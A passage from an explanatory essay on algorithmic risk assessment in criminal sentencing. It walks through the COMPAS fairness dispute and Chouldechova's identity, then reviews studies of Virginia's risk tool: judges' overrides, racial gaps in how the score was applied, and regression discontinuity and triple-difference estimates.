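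Researchers can partly work around the missing data by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 70. A researcher can have an algorithm choose the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare arrests among the remaining 70 with arrests among the strict judge's 70. The outcomes are all known because the algorithm only detains people whom the lenient judge released. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in such comparisons, algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges. Researchers cannot use this method to study defendants whom every judge would detain, and they are still counting arrests rather than crimes.

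Sentencing tools have a milder version of the problem. Virginia's developers could follow people once they returned to the community, so the outcome was usually delayed rather than missing. But people who serve two years leave prison older, and prison may have changed them, so their later convictions are only indirect evidence of what they would have done on probation, which a judge considering diversion needs to know.

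### Why false positive rates differ

Suppose the records were complete and accurate after all. A tool could still make different kinds of mistakes for two groups that reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

*FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

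- *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, as measured in the records. Statisticians call it the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool classed as low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool had nevertheless classed as high risk.

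The identity follows from counting people. For example, two groups of 100 people could both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. If the first group's recorded reoffending rate is 50 percent, the tool classes 30 of its 50 reoffenders as high risk. Those 30 must be 60 percent of everyone classed as high risk, so the tool classes 50 people that way, including 20 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 20 out of the group's 50 non-reoffenders, or 40 percent.

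In the second group, the recorded reoffending rate is 30 percent. The tool labels 30 people high risk, including 18 of the 30 reoffenders, so 12 of the 70 non-reoffenders are false positives, a rate of about 17 percent. People labeled high risk have the same recorded reoffending rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk in the first group.

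If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool produces no false positives. Better inputs can reduce errors but cannot remove this constraint.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that ProPublica's own data showed the opposite. The figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* come from people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above "low" as high risk.

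| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending rate (*p*) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe emphasized that a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

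Both sides' numbers were correct. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45 percent, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23 percent, for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders, because Black defendants had higher scores and the same cutoff applied to everyone.

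Chouldechova found large racial gaps even at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. The gap in false positive rates also remained among people charged only with misdemeanors. After adjusting for age, gender, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones. Closing the gap while keeping PPV equal would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent.

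ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects it and puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36 percent, down from 45 percent. The correction barely changes the error rates ProPublica emphasized, but it changes predictive values. If the error rates stay the same, the overall positive predictive value falls from 61 percent to about 52 percent, so a high-risk label was a weaker signal of reoffending than either side's figures suggested.

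The choice between the two measures is harder to settle with arithmetic. Mayson objects to equalizing false positive rates because nobody knows at the time of scoring who will reoffend. If someone with an estimated 60 percent risk does not reoffend, the estimate may still have been right. That seems correct about forecasts, but a high-risk label still harms people who would not have reoffended. If each such label added a year to a sentence, the Broward error rates would add an average of about two and a half more months for Black non-reoffenders than for white ones.

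Northpointe's defense also treats the recorded base rates as accurate measures of offending. In the imaginary city with uneven patrols, the records would show a PPV of 30 percent for both groups, with false positive rates of 70 percent for Black defendants and 21 percent for white defendants. The tool's maker could truthfully cite equal PPVs and different rearrest rates, even though the two groups offended equally often. Chouldechova acknowledges that fairness tests may mislead if police catch offenders from different groups at different rates.

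### Would judges do any better with the same records?

Mayson argues that prediction itself is the source of the inequality. Predicting from past data means assuming that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, accurate estimates of the risk of arrest will be higher for Black people on average, whether a formula or a person makes them. Leaving out inputs correlated with race makes the prediction less accurate, and equalizing one kind of error usually makes another less equal.

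Mayson gives two reasons why arrest records might differ by race. Police may have arrested Black people more often than their offending would explain, or the groups may have committed a crime at different rates, which Mayson attributes to segregation and deprivation rather than any innate tendency. In the first case, a developer would need to know the true offending rates to correct the data, and these are generally unknown. In the second, the data are accurate, but the predictions will still be unequal across racial groups.

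Mayson and others argue that if courts stopped using risk assessment, as critics often recommend, judges would predict the same events from the same criminal records, with their own biases added and less chance for anyone to check their reasoning. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment described in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, people recruited online predicted reoffending from seven facts that did not include race, with almost the same accuracy and racial skew as COMPAS. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which New Jersey judges recorded predictions for 960 defendants in the late 1970s. The correlation with what the defendants had done 20 years later was only about 0.2. They also cite an estimate that racial discrimination accounts for around two thirds of the gap in pretrial release rates between Black and white defendants.

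The reply is a strong argument against the idea that removing the score would remove the inequality, but a weaker defense of adding a score. Unlike a checklist, a judge who knows that police patrol a neighborhood heavily can discount a drug arrest there, though it is unclear how often judges do so. Judges at sentencing may also care more about blame than about risk. If so, a score could make them give the criminal record more weight. Mayson accepts that adding an algorithm to a judge's own assessment is likely to compound the racial effects of both. Virginia's judges work under this kind of arrangement.

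## How Virginia judges depart from the score

Judges in Virginia can ignore the box that recommends a defendant for alternative punishment. If they always did, the racial gap in scores would have no effect on sentences. Comparing the sentences of defendants with and without a tick in the box is a poor way to test whether the recommendation affects sentences, because defendants with a tick have lower scores and often shorter records, so judges would probably have been more lenient with them anyway.

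### The jump in sentences at the cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Suppose a defendant with 30 points gets a tick and a defendant with 31 does not. Defendants one point apart should differ very little in risk, so if judges sentence them very differently, the tick is the likely cause.

Few defendants score exactly at the cutoff, so researchers also use people a little further away. They fit one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to the outcomes above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff:

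*Outcome = α + β₁ × score + β₂ × above + β₃ × (score × above) + controls + error*

Here the score is measured in points from the cutoff, and "above" is 1 for defendants who do not get the recommendation and 0 for those who do. The coefficient β₂ is the jump at the cutoff, β₁ is the slope of the line below it, and β₃ is the change in slope above it.

Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, so the recommendation had an effect, but its size is uncertain. In the online appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences were about 1.75 months longer just above the cutoff, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

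This result only covers people near the cutoff. To study everyone else, Stevenson and Doleac predicted each defendant's score from age, offense and record, because nobody sentenced before July 2002 had an actual score. After Virginia introduced the tool, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

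The overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants did not change, so more leniency below the cutoff must have come with more severity above it. Judges apparently treated a blank box as a bad sign, although it had no such meaning under the guidelines. A tool can change who goes to prison without changing how many people do, which helps explain why a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that risk assessment had little to no impact on incarceration rates in Virginia and Kentucky.

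The jump was largest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the first two years of statewide use. It was already smaller when Stevenson and Doleac moved the two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. It may have faded because judges tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or because the influence of the training and publicity around its launch wore off.

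### How often judges follow the recommendation

In Stevenson and Doleac's data from the early years, judges diverted 44 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those it did not. The analysis covered 3,943 low-risk and 7,598 higher-risk defendants, so judges overrode the tool in about 30 percent of cases, mostly by not diverting defendants it had recommended for diversion.

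Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, published in the *California Law Review*, reports similar behavior more than a decade later. In fiscal year 2016, judges gave an alternative sentence to 42 percent of low-risk defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk ones. Almost half of the defendants with alternative sentences still got some jail time.

Judges varied widely around these averages. One judge gave alternatives to only 7 percent of low-risk defendants, while another gave them to 85 percent. For higher-risk defendants, the rate ranged from zero to 60 percent. A low-risk defendant in front of one judge could therefore have a lower chance of an alternative than a higher-risk defendant in front of another.

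Garrett and Monahan also mailed a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied. About eight in ten thought sentences for drug and property offenders should consider the risk of new crimes, but only about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. Around a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges receive almost no training on the tool.

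The judges who replied may have had stronger views than those who didn't, and they may not sentence the way they said they do. Still, their answers fit the sentencing data. Most judges seem to accept the idea of sentencing by risk but feel little obligation to follow this particular score.

About six in ten judges thought that judges would give more alternative sentences if they had to explain in writing why they refused a recommended alternative. Two thirds opposed such a rule, often because of the extra paperwork.

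### Who benefits from overrides

Judges have enough discretion that their overrides could widen the racial gap in scores or undo it. A judge might show Black defendants more leniency than white defendants with the same score because the judge thinks the inputs are unfair to them, or less leniency because the judge trusts a low-risk label less when the defendant is Black.

To see which happened more often, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same score and the same guidelines-recommended sentence. In the 2019 version of their study, among defendants the tool had not recommended for diversion, judges were 2.9 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants. That is a fairly large difference, since judges diverted only 16 percent of this group.

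Among defendants with a recommendation, the gap was 1.5 points in the same direction and was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 4.4-point disadvantage for Black defendants to a 1.4-point advantage. The gap could therefore be as large as the one above the cutoff, and the result does not show that judges treated low-risk defendants equally. The difference between the two estimates is also well within the margin of error.

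The gap above the cutoff grew to 4.5 points when Stevenson and Doleac also adjusted for age, gender, employment and a second risk score they had built. Judges were more lenient toward young and unemployed defendants. Black defendants above the cutoff were probably more often young or unemployed, which would have hidden part of the gap.

Diversion is a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't measure sentence length. In the appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac therefore analyze the logarithm of the sentence, in which equal differences correspond to equal percentage changes. The table gives the gaps they found as they added controls, with approximate percentages in brackets. Every row also adjusts for gender, employment and marital status.

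| Defendants compared have the same... | Black defendants, relative to white | Under 23, relative to older |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | +0.240 (27% longer) | −0.294 (25% shorter) |
| ...and recommended sentence | +0.141 (15% longer) | −0.269 (24% shorter) |
| ...and judge | +0.115 (12% longer) | −0.262 (23% shorter) |
| ...and second risk score | +0.118 (13% longer) | −0.258 (23% shorter) |

The comparison holds the risk score fixed, so the score gap can't explain the 27 percent in the first row. That figure is not yet good evidence of unequal treatment, though, because two people with the same score can have committed crimes of very different seriousness. A young first offender and an older man with a long record might score the same.

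Adding the recommended sentence controls for the differences in offense and record that the guidelines count, and removes about two fifths of the gap. The third row compares defendants who went before the same judge. If Black defendants more often live in places with severe judges, they will get longer sentences even when each judge treats everyone alike. This appears to explain only a little of the gap.

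The last control tests whether the gap arose because judges predicted reoffending better than Virginia's checklist. It adds the second risk score, which draws on much more of the criminal record and, in this version, includes race. If judges gave Black defendants longer sentences only because race, or some part of the record that the checklist omits, predicted new convictions, adding this score should have shrunk the gap. It had no visible effect. But the second score is barely more accurate than Virginia's, so this result rules out only explanations based on predictions that a statistician could make from the state's records.

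The remaining 13 percent gap in sentence length may mostly reflect the gap in diversion. It does not mean that each Black defendant served a sentence 13 percent longer. Stevenson and Doleac used the logarithm of sentence length, and because zero has no logarithm, they counted any sentence shorter than two weeks as two weeks, including sentences with no confinement. On that scale, the difference between no confinement and a year is very large. If Black defendants were three percentage points more likely to get a one-year sentence instead of no confinement, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.10.

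By contrast, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, on both sides of the cutoff. Youth raises a defendant's score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency, on the view that immaturity makes a person less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac take this leniency as a sign that judges were pursuing other goals, not just making bad predictions. Judges were also about 4 percentage points more likely to divert women than men.

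The score disadvantages both young and Black defendants. Judges overrode it to help young defendants but, on average, did not do so for Black defendants.

### A larger study finds the gap among low-risk defendants

Yi-Jen Ho, who teaches management science at Tulane University, examined over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia with Wael Jabr and Yifan Zhang. Like Stevenson and Doleac, they found in their working paper, *AI Enforcement* (2023), that judges responded to the tool. According to Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), a recommendation from the tool made low-risk defendants 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny.

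Ho found that judges generally sentenced Black and white defendants equally harshly on the basis of their risk scores alone, but that when the tool recommended an alternative, judges refused it more often for Black defendants. Compared with similar white defendants, Black defendants missed out on probation "by 6%" and got jail terms averaging a month longer. Ho's override gap is below the cutoff, while Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version has clear evidence of a gap only above it.

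Below the cutoff, the studies' results may be consistent. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 6 percent is a relative difference or a number of percentage points. If it is relative, and judges diverted about 44 percent of low-risk defendants, the gap is only about 2.6 percentage points. That is well within Stevenson and Doleac's confidence interval, and a study with several times as many cases could detect a gap that theirs missed. A gap of 6 percentage points would be harder to reconcile with their estimate.

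The studies may also measure different outcomes. Stevenson and Doleac count a defendant facing prison as diverted even if the judge imposes a shorter term in a local jail. If judges tended to give low-risk white defendants probation and low-risk Black defendants jail instead of prison, the two groups would have similar diversion rates but different chances of probation. Ho's finding of longer jail terms would be consistent with that pattern.

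Timing could matter too. Virginia's courts scored roughly 6,000 to 7,500 defendants a year in the periods with available counts, so 50,000 convictions probably cover seven years or more. Stevenson and Doleac's override estimates come from the tool's first years, when judges paid the most attention to it. When judges took the recommendation less seriously, other influences, including race, could have affected their decisions more.

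None of this explains why Ho found roughly equal treatment apart from the recommendation, while Stevenson and Doleac found a gap among higher-risk defendants. The studies may use different controls, or the pattern may have changed over the years. Both studies find that where judges' departures from the score differed by race, they favored white defendants. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on whether it happens above or below the cutoff.

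### How much comes from scores and how much from overrides

A racial gap in diversion can arise because fewer Black defendants are below the cutoff, or because judges are harsher toward Black defendants within the low-risk or higher-risk class. The total splits exactly into these two parts:

*Score part = (sW − sB) × (average dL − average dH)*

*Override part = average s × (dL,W − dL,B) + (1 − average s) × (dH,W − dH,B)*

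- *s* is the share of a group that the tool classes as low risk.
- *dL* is the diversion rate among low-risk defendants, and *dH* the rate among the rest.
- W and B stand for white and Black defendants, and "average" means halfway between the two groups' figures.

In the hypothetical example from the first section, 50 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of Black defendants were low risk. Judges diverted 50 percent of the low-risk white defendants, 40 percent of the low-risk Black defendants, and nobody else. The score part of the gap is the 10-point difference in low-risk shares times the average diversion rate of 0.45, or 4.5 points. The override part is the 10-point difference in diversion rates times the average low-risk share of 0.45, also 4.5 points. Together they make up the nine-point gap.

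In an illustration using Virginia's figures, 53 percent of white defendants and 42 percent of Black defendants are low risk, and the average diversion rate is 44 percent for low-risk defendants and 16 percent for the rest. The score part is the 11-point difference in low-risk shares times the 28-point difference in diversion rates (11 × 0.28), or about 3.1 percentage points. An average of 52.5 percent of the two groups score above the cutoff. If white defendants above the cutoff get diversion 3 points more often than Black defendants above it, and there is no gap below it, the override part is 0.525 × 3, or about 1.6 points. White defendants would then be 4.7 points more likely to get diversion, and scores would account for two thirds of that difference.

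The override part is sensitive to which results one uses:

| Assumed override gap | Score part | Override part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points above the cutoff, none below | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 points above the cutoff, 1.5 below | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| None above the cutoff, 2.6 points below (Ho's 6% as a relative difference) | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| None above the cutoff, 6 points below (Ho's 6% as percentage points) | 3.1 | 2.9 |

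These figures are rough for two reasons. The shares of 53 and 42 percent are for defendants facing prison, while the diversion rates also cover those facing jail. Only about a third of that wider group was low risk, which would give overrides above the cutoff more weight. The split is also exact only for raw diversion rates, but the override gaps used here are adjusted for the exact score and recommended sentence.

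The score part is also not the amount of inequality that the tool caused. It uses the 28-point difference in diversion rates between low-risk and higher-risk defendants, and much of that difference would exist without any tool, because judges can see a criminal record for themselves. At the cutoff, where defendants are otherwise alike, missing the recommendation raised the chance of incarceration by only 6 points. With 6 in place of 28, the score part would be about 0.7 points. (Incarceration and diversion are not quite the same outcome, so this is only a guide.)

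Overrides worked differently for young defendants. Those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older defendants to be classified as low risk, which by the same arithmetic would lower their diversion rate by about 4 points. Judges' leniency toward them raised it by nearly 7 points, so on these figures they ended up slightly more likely than older defendants to get diversion.

A tool with no racial gap in its scores would remove the part of the disparity that comes from scores, but could leave the part that comes from judges overriding the tool. Stevenson and Doleac write in the published version of their study that making the scores less biased "will not necessarily reduce bias in use" (quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026). It is also hard to predict how judges would use such a tool. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*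 (2023) simulates alternative tools on 22,433 Virginia sentencings by 206 judges, but has to assume that judges would follow or ignore a new tool in the same pattern as the old one.

### Other explanations for the override gap

A racial gap in overrides does not prove that judges discriminate, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways the data don't record, and judges are not the only people who decide sentences.

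#### Facts missing from the records

Judges see information that is not on a worksheet. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of facts a judge might use and a tool could not. They distinguish these from noise, such as a defendant's demeanor or the judge's fatigue, which can sway a decision but reveal little about risk.

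Stevenson and Doleac's controls explain only 39 percent of the variation in log sentences in Virginia, so facts missing from their data could explain much of the rest. Those facts would account for the racial gap only if they were less favorable to Black defendants on average. Some might be, for reasons that have little to do with risk. For example, a defendant whose family can pay for private drug treatment can point to that treatment at sentencing.

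Ho's study offers some evidence that judges do not refuse alternatives to incarceration at random. Tulane University reports that about 14 percent of low-risk defendants reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with nearly 26 percent when the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have refused alternatives to the defendants most likely to reoffend, in which case the figures would support the judges' decisions.

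Stevenson and Doleac's results support this second reading. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be incarcerated, were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven, partly because people in prison have less opportunity to commit crimes. Even so, there is no sign that incarceration caused the extra reoffending in Ho's figures.

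Even if judges can spot risk that the score misses, they might still apply a stricter standard to Black defendants. One way to check would be to compare how often Black and white low-risk defendants reoffended after judges denied them an alternative. If the Black defendants reoffended less, judges had probably denied them on weaker grounds. The announcement does not break down reoffending rates by race.

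#### Plea agreements and prosecutors

Judges often approve a plea agreement rather than choose a sentence themselves. Under an agreement, the prosecutor may drop charges, recommend a sentence that the judge can reject, or fix a specific sentence. A judge who rejects the agreement has to hand the case to another judge. Stevenson and Doleac had no good data on how often each kind of agreement occurs, but heard that fixed sentences were common.

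An apparent override by a judge may therefore reflect a prosecutor's plea offer. If prosecutors offer probation more readily to white defendants and judges approve nearly every agreement, the data will show a racial gap in overrides even if judges themselves treat all defendants alike. Judges may still share some of the responsibility, because lawyers consider what the judge will accept when they bargain. The effect on the defendant is the same either way, but a reform aimed only at judges would miss part of the problem.

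Prosecutors' decisions could also make the gap look smaller than it is. Dropping a charge can lower the sentence the guidelines recommend. If prosecutors drop charges more often for white defendants, comparing people with the same recommended sentence hides that advantage, because it attributes the lower recommendation to the crime itself.

#### Local treatment options

Seven in ten judges in Garrett and Monahan's survey called the alternatives in their area less than adequate, and another 5 percent said there were hardly any. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service. Three quarters of the judges said that more options would change how they sentenced. Sentencing records support their answers. *Judging Risk* reports a substantial correlation between the treatment available in a district and the use of alternatives without jail. In *Risk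 and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia, local programs also came up as an influence on judges.

This could create a racial gap if Black defendants were more likely to live in areas with few programs. But it probably explains little of the gap in the appendix. Comparing defendants before the same judge reduced the gap in log sentences only from 0.141 to 0.115, and outside the larger counties, that mostly means comparing defendants in the same county, with the same programs and the same prosecutor's office. Treatment could still matter within a county if Black defendants have a harder time getting a spot in a program, or if judges are less inclined to offer them one.

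#### Scores that nobody filled in

All of these comparisons leave out eligible defendants without a score. They made up about 12 percent of eligible defendants in Garrett and Monahan's data and 30 percent in Stevenson and Doleac's. Plea agreements are one reason their forms are missing.

In fiscal year 2016, 40 percent of defendants with no score on file got an alternative sentence, compared with 42 percent of low-risk defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk ones. Either most of the unscored defendants would have been low risk, or defendants who would have scored as higher risk can greatly improve their chances of an alternative sentence by making a deal before anyone fills in the form. The true racial gap in leniency is larger than the override gap among scored defendants if white defendants get such deals more often, and smaller if Black defendants do.

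## Whether adopting the score widened the racial gap in Virginia

Neither the score gap nor the override gap shows that Virginia's tool widened racial disparities in sentencing, because judges may have been just as harsh toward Black defendants before July 2002. If a judge already gave longer sentences to people with prior incarcerations, a score that counts prior incarcerations may have changed that judge's sentences very little.

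Sentencing in Virginia was "already quite racially disparate" without the tool, according to a revised abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's study. In theory, the tool could have narrowed the gap. People who know little about an individual sometimes rely on generalizations about that person's group, which economists call *statistical discrimination*. Stevenson and Doleac cite research finding that employers who could no longer see criminal records hired fewer Black applicants, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. A risk score gives judges more information about each defendant, so they might rely less on race.

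This effect was probably weak in Virginia, because the guidelines worksheets already gave judges much of the information in the score. Some evidence also points the other way. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment with hypothetical cases in which seeing a risk assessment widened the gap between practicing judges' sentences for poorer and richer defendants.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

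Comparing the racial gap in sentences before and after July 2002 is not enough to isolate the net effect of adopting the score, because sentences change for many reasons. For example, if prosecutors had become tougher that summer on a drug that was more common among Black defendants, the gap would have grown even without the score.

Stevenson and Doleac got around this by comparing felony cases that were eligible for the tool with felony cases that were not. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which takes the change in an outcome for a group affected by a policy and subtracts the change for an unaffected group. Here the unaffected group includes people convicted of burglary or robbery, and drug offenders whose guidelines already recommended no confinement. The subtraction removes any change that affected eligible and ineligible defendants equally.

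To study the racial gap, they added a third comparison, between Black and white defendants, which makes this a *triple-difference* design. The table illustrates the design with invented incarceration rates.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, Black | 82% | 85% | +3 |
| Eligible, white | 76% | 75% | −1 |
| Ineligible, Black | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| Ineligible, white | 55% | 55% | 0 |

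The racial gap grew by 4 points among eligible defendants, from 6 to 10, and by 3 points among defendants who could not have had a score. The triple-difference estimate of the tool's effect is therefore 4 − 3, or 1 point, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 4.

In practice, researchers estimate this with a regression:

*Outcome = α + β₀ (after × eligible) + β₁ (after × eligible × Black) + β₂ eligible + β₃ after + β₄ Black + β₅ (eligible × Black) + β₆ (after × Black) + controls + error*

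"After", "eligible" and "Black" are each 1 or 0. The coefficient β₁ is the triple difference. β₅ accounts for any difference in the racial gap between eligible and other defendants before the tool, and β₆ accounts for changes in the gap common to all cases. The controls include the recommended sentence, the offense, age, recent record and the individual judge.

Difference-in-differences assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the tool, outcomes for eligible and ineligible defendants would have changed by the same amount. The triple difference makes a slightly weaker assumption. It allows sentences for eligible defendants to have changed differently from those for ineligible defendants, as long as that difference was the same for both races. The result would be wrong if something else, such as a crackdown on one drug, changed the racial gap for eligible defendants only around July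 2002.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, but Stevenson and Doleac checked for signs that comparing eligible and ineligible defendants would be misleading. The two groups' trends did not diverge before adoption, although the comparison by race in the 2019 version starts in fiscal year 2001, which leaves only two years to compare. The mix of cases was also stable. In the online appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the Black share of eligible defendants fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the ineligible group, well within the margin of error. The one policy change that coincided with the tool made juvenile records easier to obtain, and it applied to all cases.

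Subtracting the change in ineligible cases would also remove part of the tool's effect if judges who got used to thinking about risk scores became tougher on high-risk people in those cases.

### The statewide result

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in the racial gap. Their main analysis covers 58,744 felony cases from two years before adoption to two years after. It leaves out sex offenses, the circuits that piloted the tool, and Alexandria and Fairfax counties, where data on race were unavailable. The table gives their 2019 estimate, followed by estimates from the published appendix that use different years or comparison groups. A positive number means outcomes became harsher for Black defendants relative to white ones. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors, and the percentages are approximate.

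| Analysis | Incarceration, percentage points | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 version, two years each side | −1.4 (−4.6 to +1.8) | +3% (−6 to +12) |
| One year each side | −2.8 (−6.5 to +0.9) | −3% (−14 to +9) |
| Three years each side | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.6) | +6% (−2 to +14) |
| Seven years in total | −0.7 (−3.4 to +1.9) | +4% (−3 to +12) |
| Compared only with ineligible drug, larceny and fraud cases | −1.2 (−5.0 to +2.6) | +3% (−6 to +13) |
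| Compared only with other offenses | −1.2 (−4.5 to +2.1) | +5% (−5 to +16) |
| Compared only with nonviolent offenses | −1.8 (−5.2 to +1.6) | +2% (−7 to +12) |

None of these estimates is statistically significant. All of the incarceration estimates are slightly negative, and all but one of the sentence estimates are slightly positive. Because the estimates mostly use the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be, but it still shows that the result does not depend on one choice of years or comparison group.

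There is fairly good evidence that adoption did not greatly widen the racial gap in who went to jail or prison. The evidence is weaker for sentence length, where the results in the 2019 version do not rule out a relative increase of 12 percent for Black defendants. The estimated change in the appendix is about 0.6 months, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to +1.4. Eligible Black defendants' sentences averaged 10.6 months before adoption, so an increase of 1.4 months would be substantial.

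The main analysis would also have missed a small effect on incarceration, because an effect had to exceed about three points to be statistically significant. The jump in sentences at the cutoff, discussed in the previous section, suggests that the score gap might add about 0.7 points to the racial gap in incarceration. The estimates in the main analysis average over all eligible defendants, about 30 percent of whom never had a score. If the tool affected only people with scores, its effect on them would be about 1.4 times the average.

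The same method did detect an effect on young defendants. After adoption, incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for eligible defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and their sentences rose by about 12 percent. In the appendix, the incarceration estimates for this group range from 3.9 to 4.9 points across the alternative years and comparison groups.

### The courts that responded most to the tool

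A statewide average mixes judges who used the score with judges who ignored it, so Stevenson and Doleac reran the triple difference on the cases of judges who seemed to respond most to the score. To identify these judges, they repeated the regression discontinuity from the previous section for each judge, measuring how much the chance of incarceration jumped at the cutoff among defendants within seven points of it. They classified judges with a jump above the median as most responsive.

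The racial gap widened in these courts. Relative to white defendants, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points (p below 0.10) and their sentences rose by about 17 percent (p below 0.05). The confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0 to 7 points for incarceration and 4 to 29 percent for sentence length.

These two findings overlap because the sentence measure again includes people who were not incarcerated. On the scale used here (the inverse hyperbolic sine, which resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros), going from no confinement to a 12-month sentence is a change of about 3.2. If the extra Black defendants who were incarcerated each got 12 months, they would account for about 11 of the 17 percent.

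Stevenson and Doleac chose judges in six ways, varying how far from the cutoff they looked and whether they measured the jump in incarceration or in sentence length. The sentence effect was between 14 and 17 percent and statistically significant in five of the six groups. In the sixth, it was 6.5 percent and not significant. The incarceration effect ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points and was significant at the 10 percent level in only one group. The headline figures for both outcomes come from the group of judges with the largest estimates.

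Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that their measure of responsiveness is noisy. Courts scored about 11,500 defendants in the tool's first two years, or roughly 70 per judge, and only some of those were near the cutoff. Some judges must have looked responsive because a few of their cases just above it happened to be more serious. The researchers argue that such luck should not create a false racial gap. In their other tests, the racial mix of defendants barely changes at the cutoff, which supports this argument. Randomly harsh sentences just above it would therefore fall on Black and white defendants about equally.

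It is harder to explain how the tool could have had such a large effect. If the score gap is 11 percentage points, the recommendation would have to change a defendant's chance of incarceration by about 33 points to widen the racial gap by 3.6 points, but the statewide jump at the cutoff was only 6 points. Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the increase to the override gap, since these judges were also more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward high-scoring Black defendants. But this would explain a widening only if judges had treated the two groups more equally before adoption, when there were no scores to compare.

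The responsive judges handled about 43 percent of the cases in the statewide analysis. For the statewide estimate to be −1.4 points, the racial gap in incarceration would have had to narrow by about 5 points in the remaining courts. This figure is rough because a regression does not weight cases exactly this way. But judges who mostly ignored the tool should have had little reason to change, so a shift that large would suggest that chance or some other local trend was affecting both groups of courts.

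Reoffending data are another reason for doubt. Longer sentences should reduce new convictions over the next three years, if only because people in prison have fewer opportunities to commit crimes. Yet in all six groups of responsive judges, reconvictions of Black defendants rose relative to those of white defendants, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Most of these estimates are not statistically significant, but they could mean that the Black defendants in these courts had become higher-risk in ways the controls missed, which might also have lengthened their sentences.

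Stevenson and Doleac call the result "a red flag on a very important issue" but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond to a score may differ from other judges in ways that also affect how they treat Black defendants. The researchers looked for links between a judge's use of the score and the judge's experience, severity and existing racial disparities, and found nothing robust. Their caution seems right. The finding is a reason to study judges elsewhere who rely heavily on risk scores, but it is weak evidence that making every judge follow the score more closely would widen the gap by 17 percent.

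### How reports and later versions treated the finding

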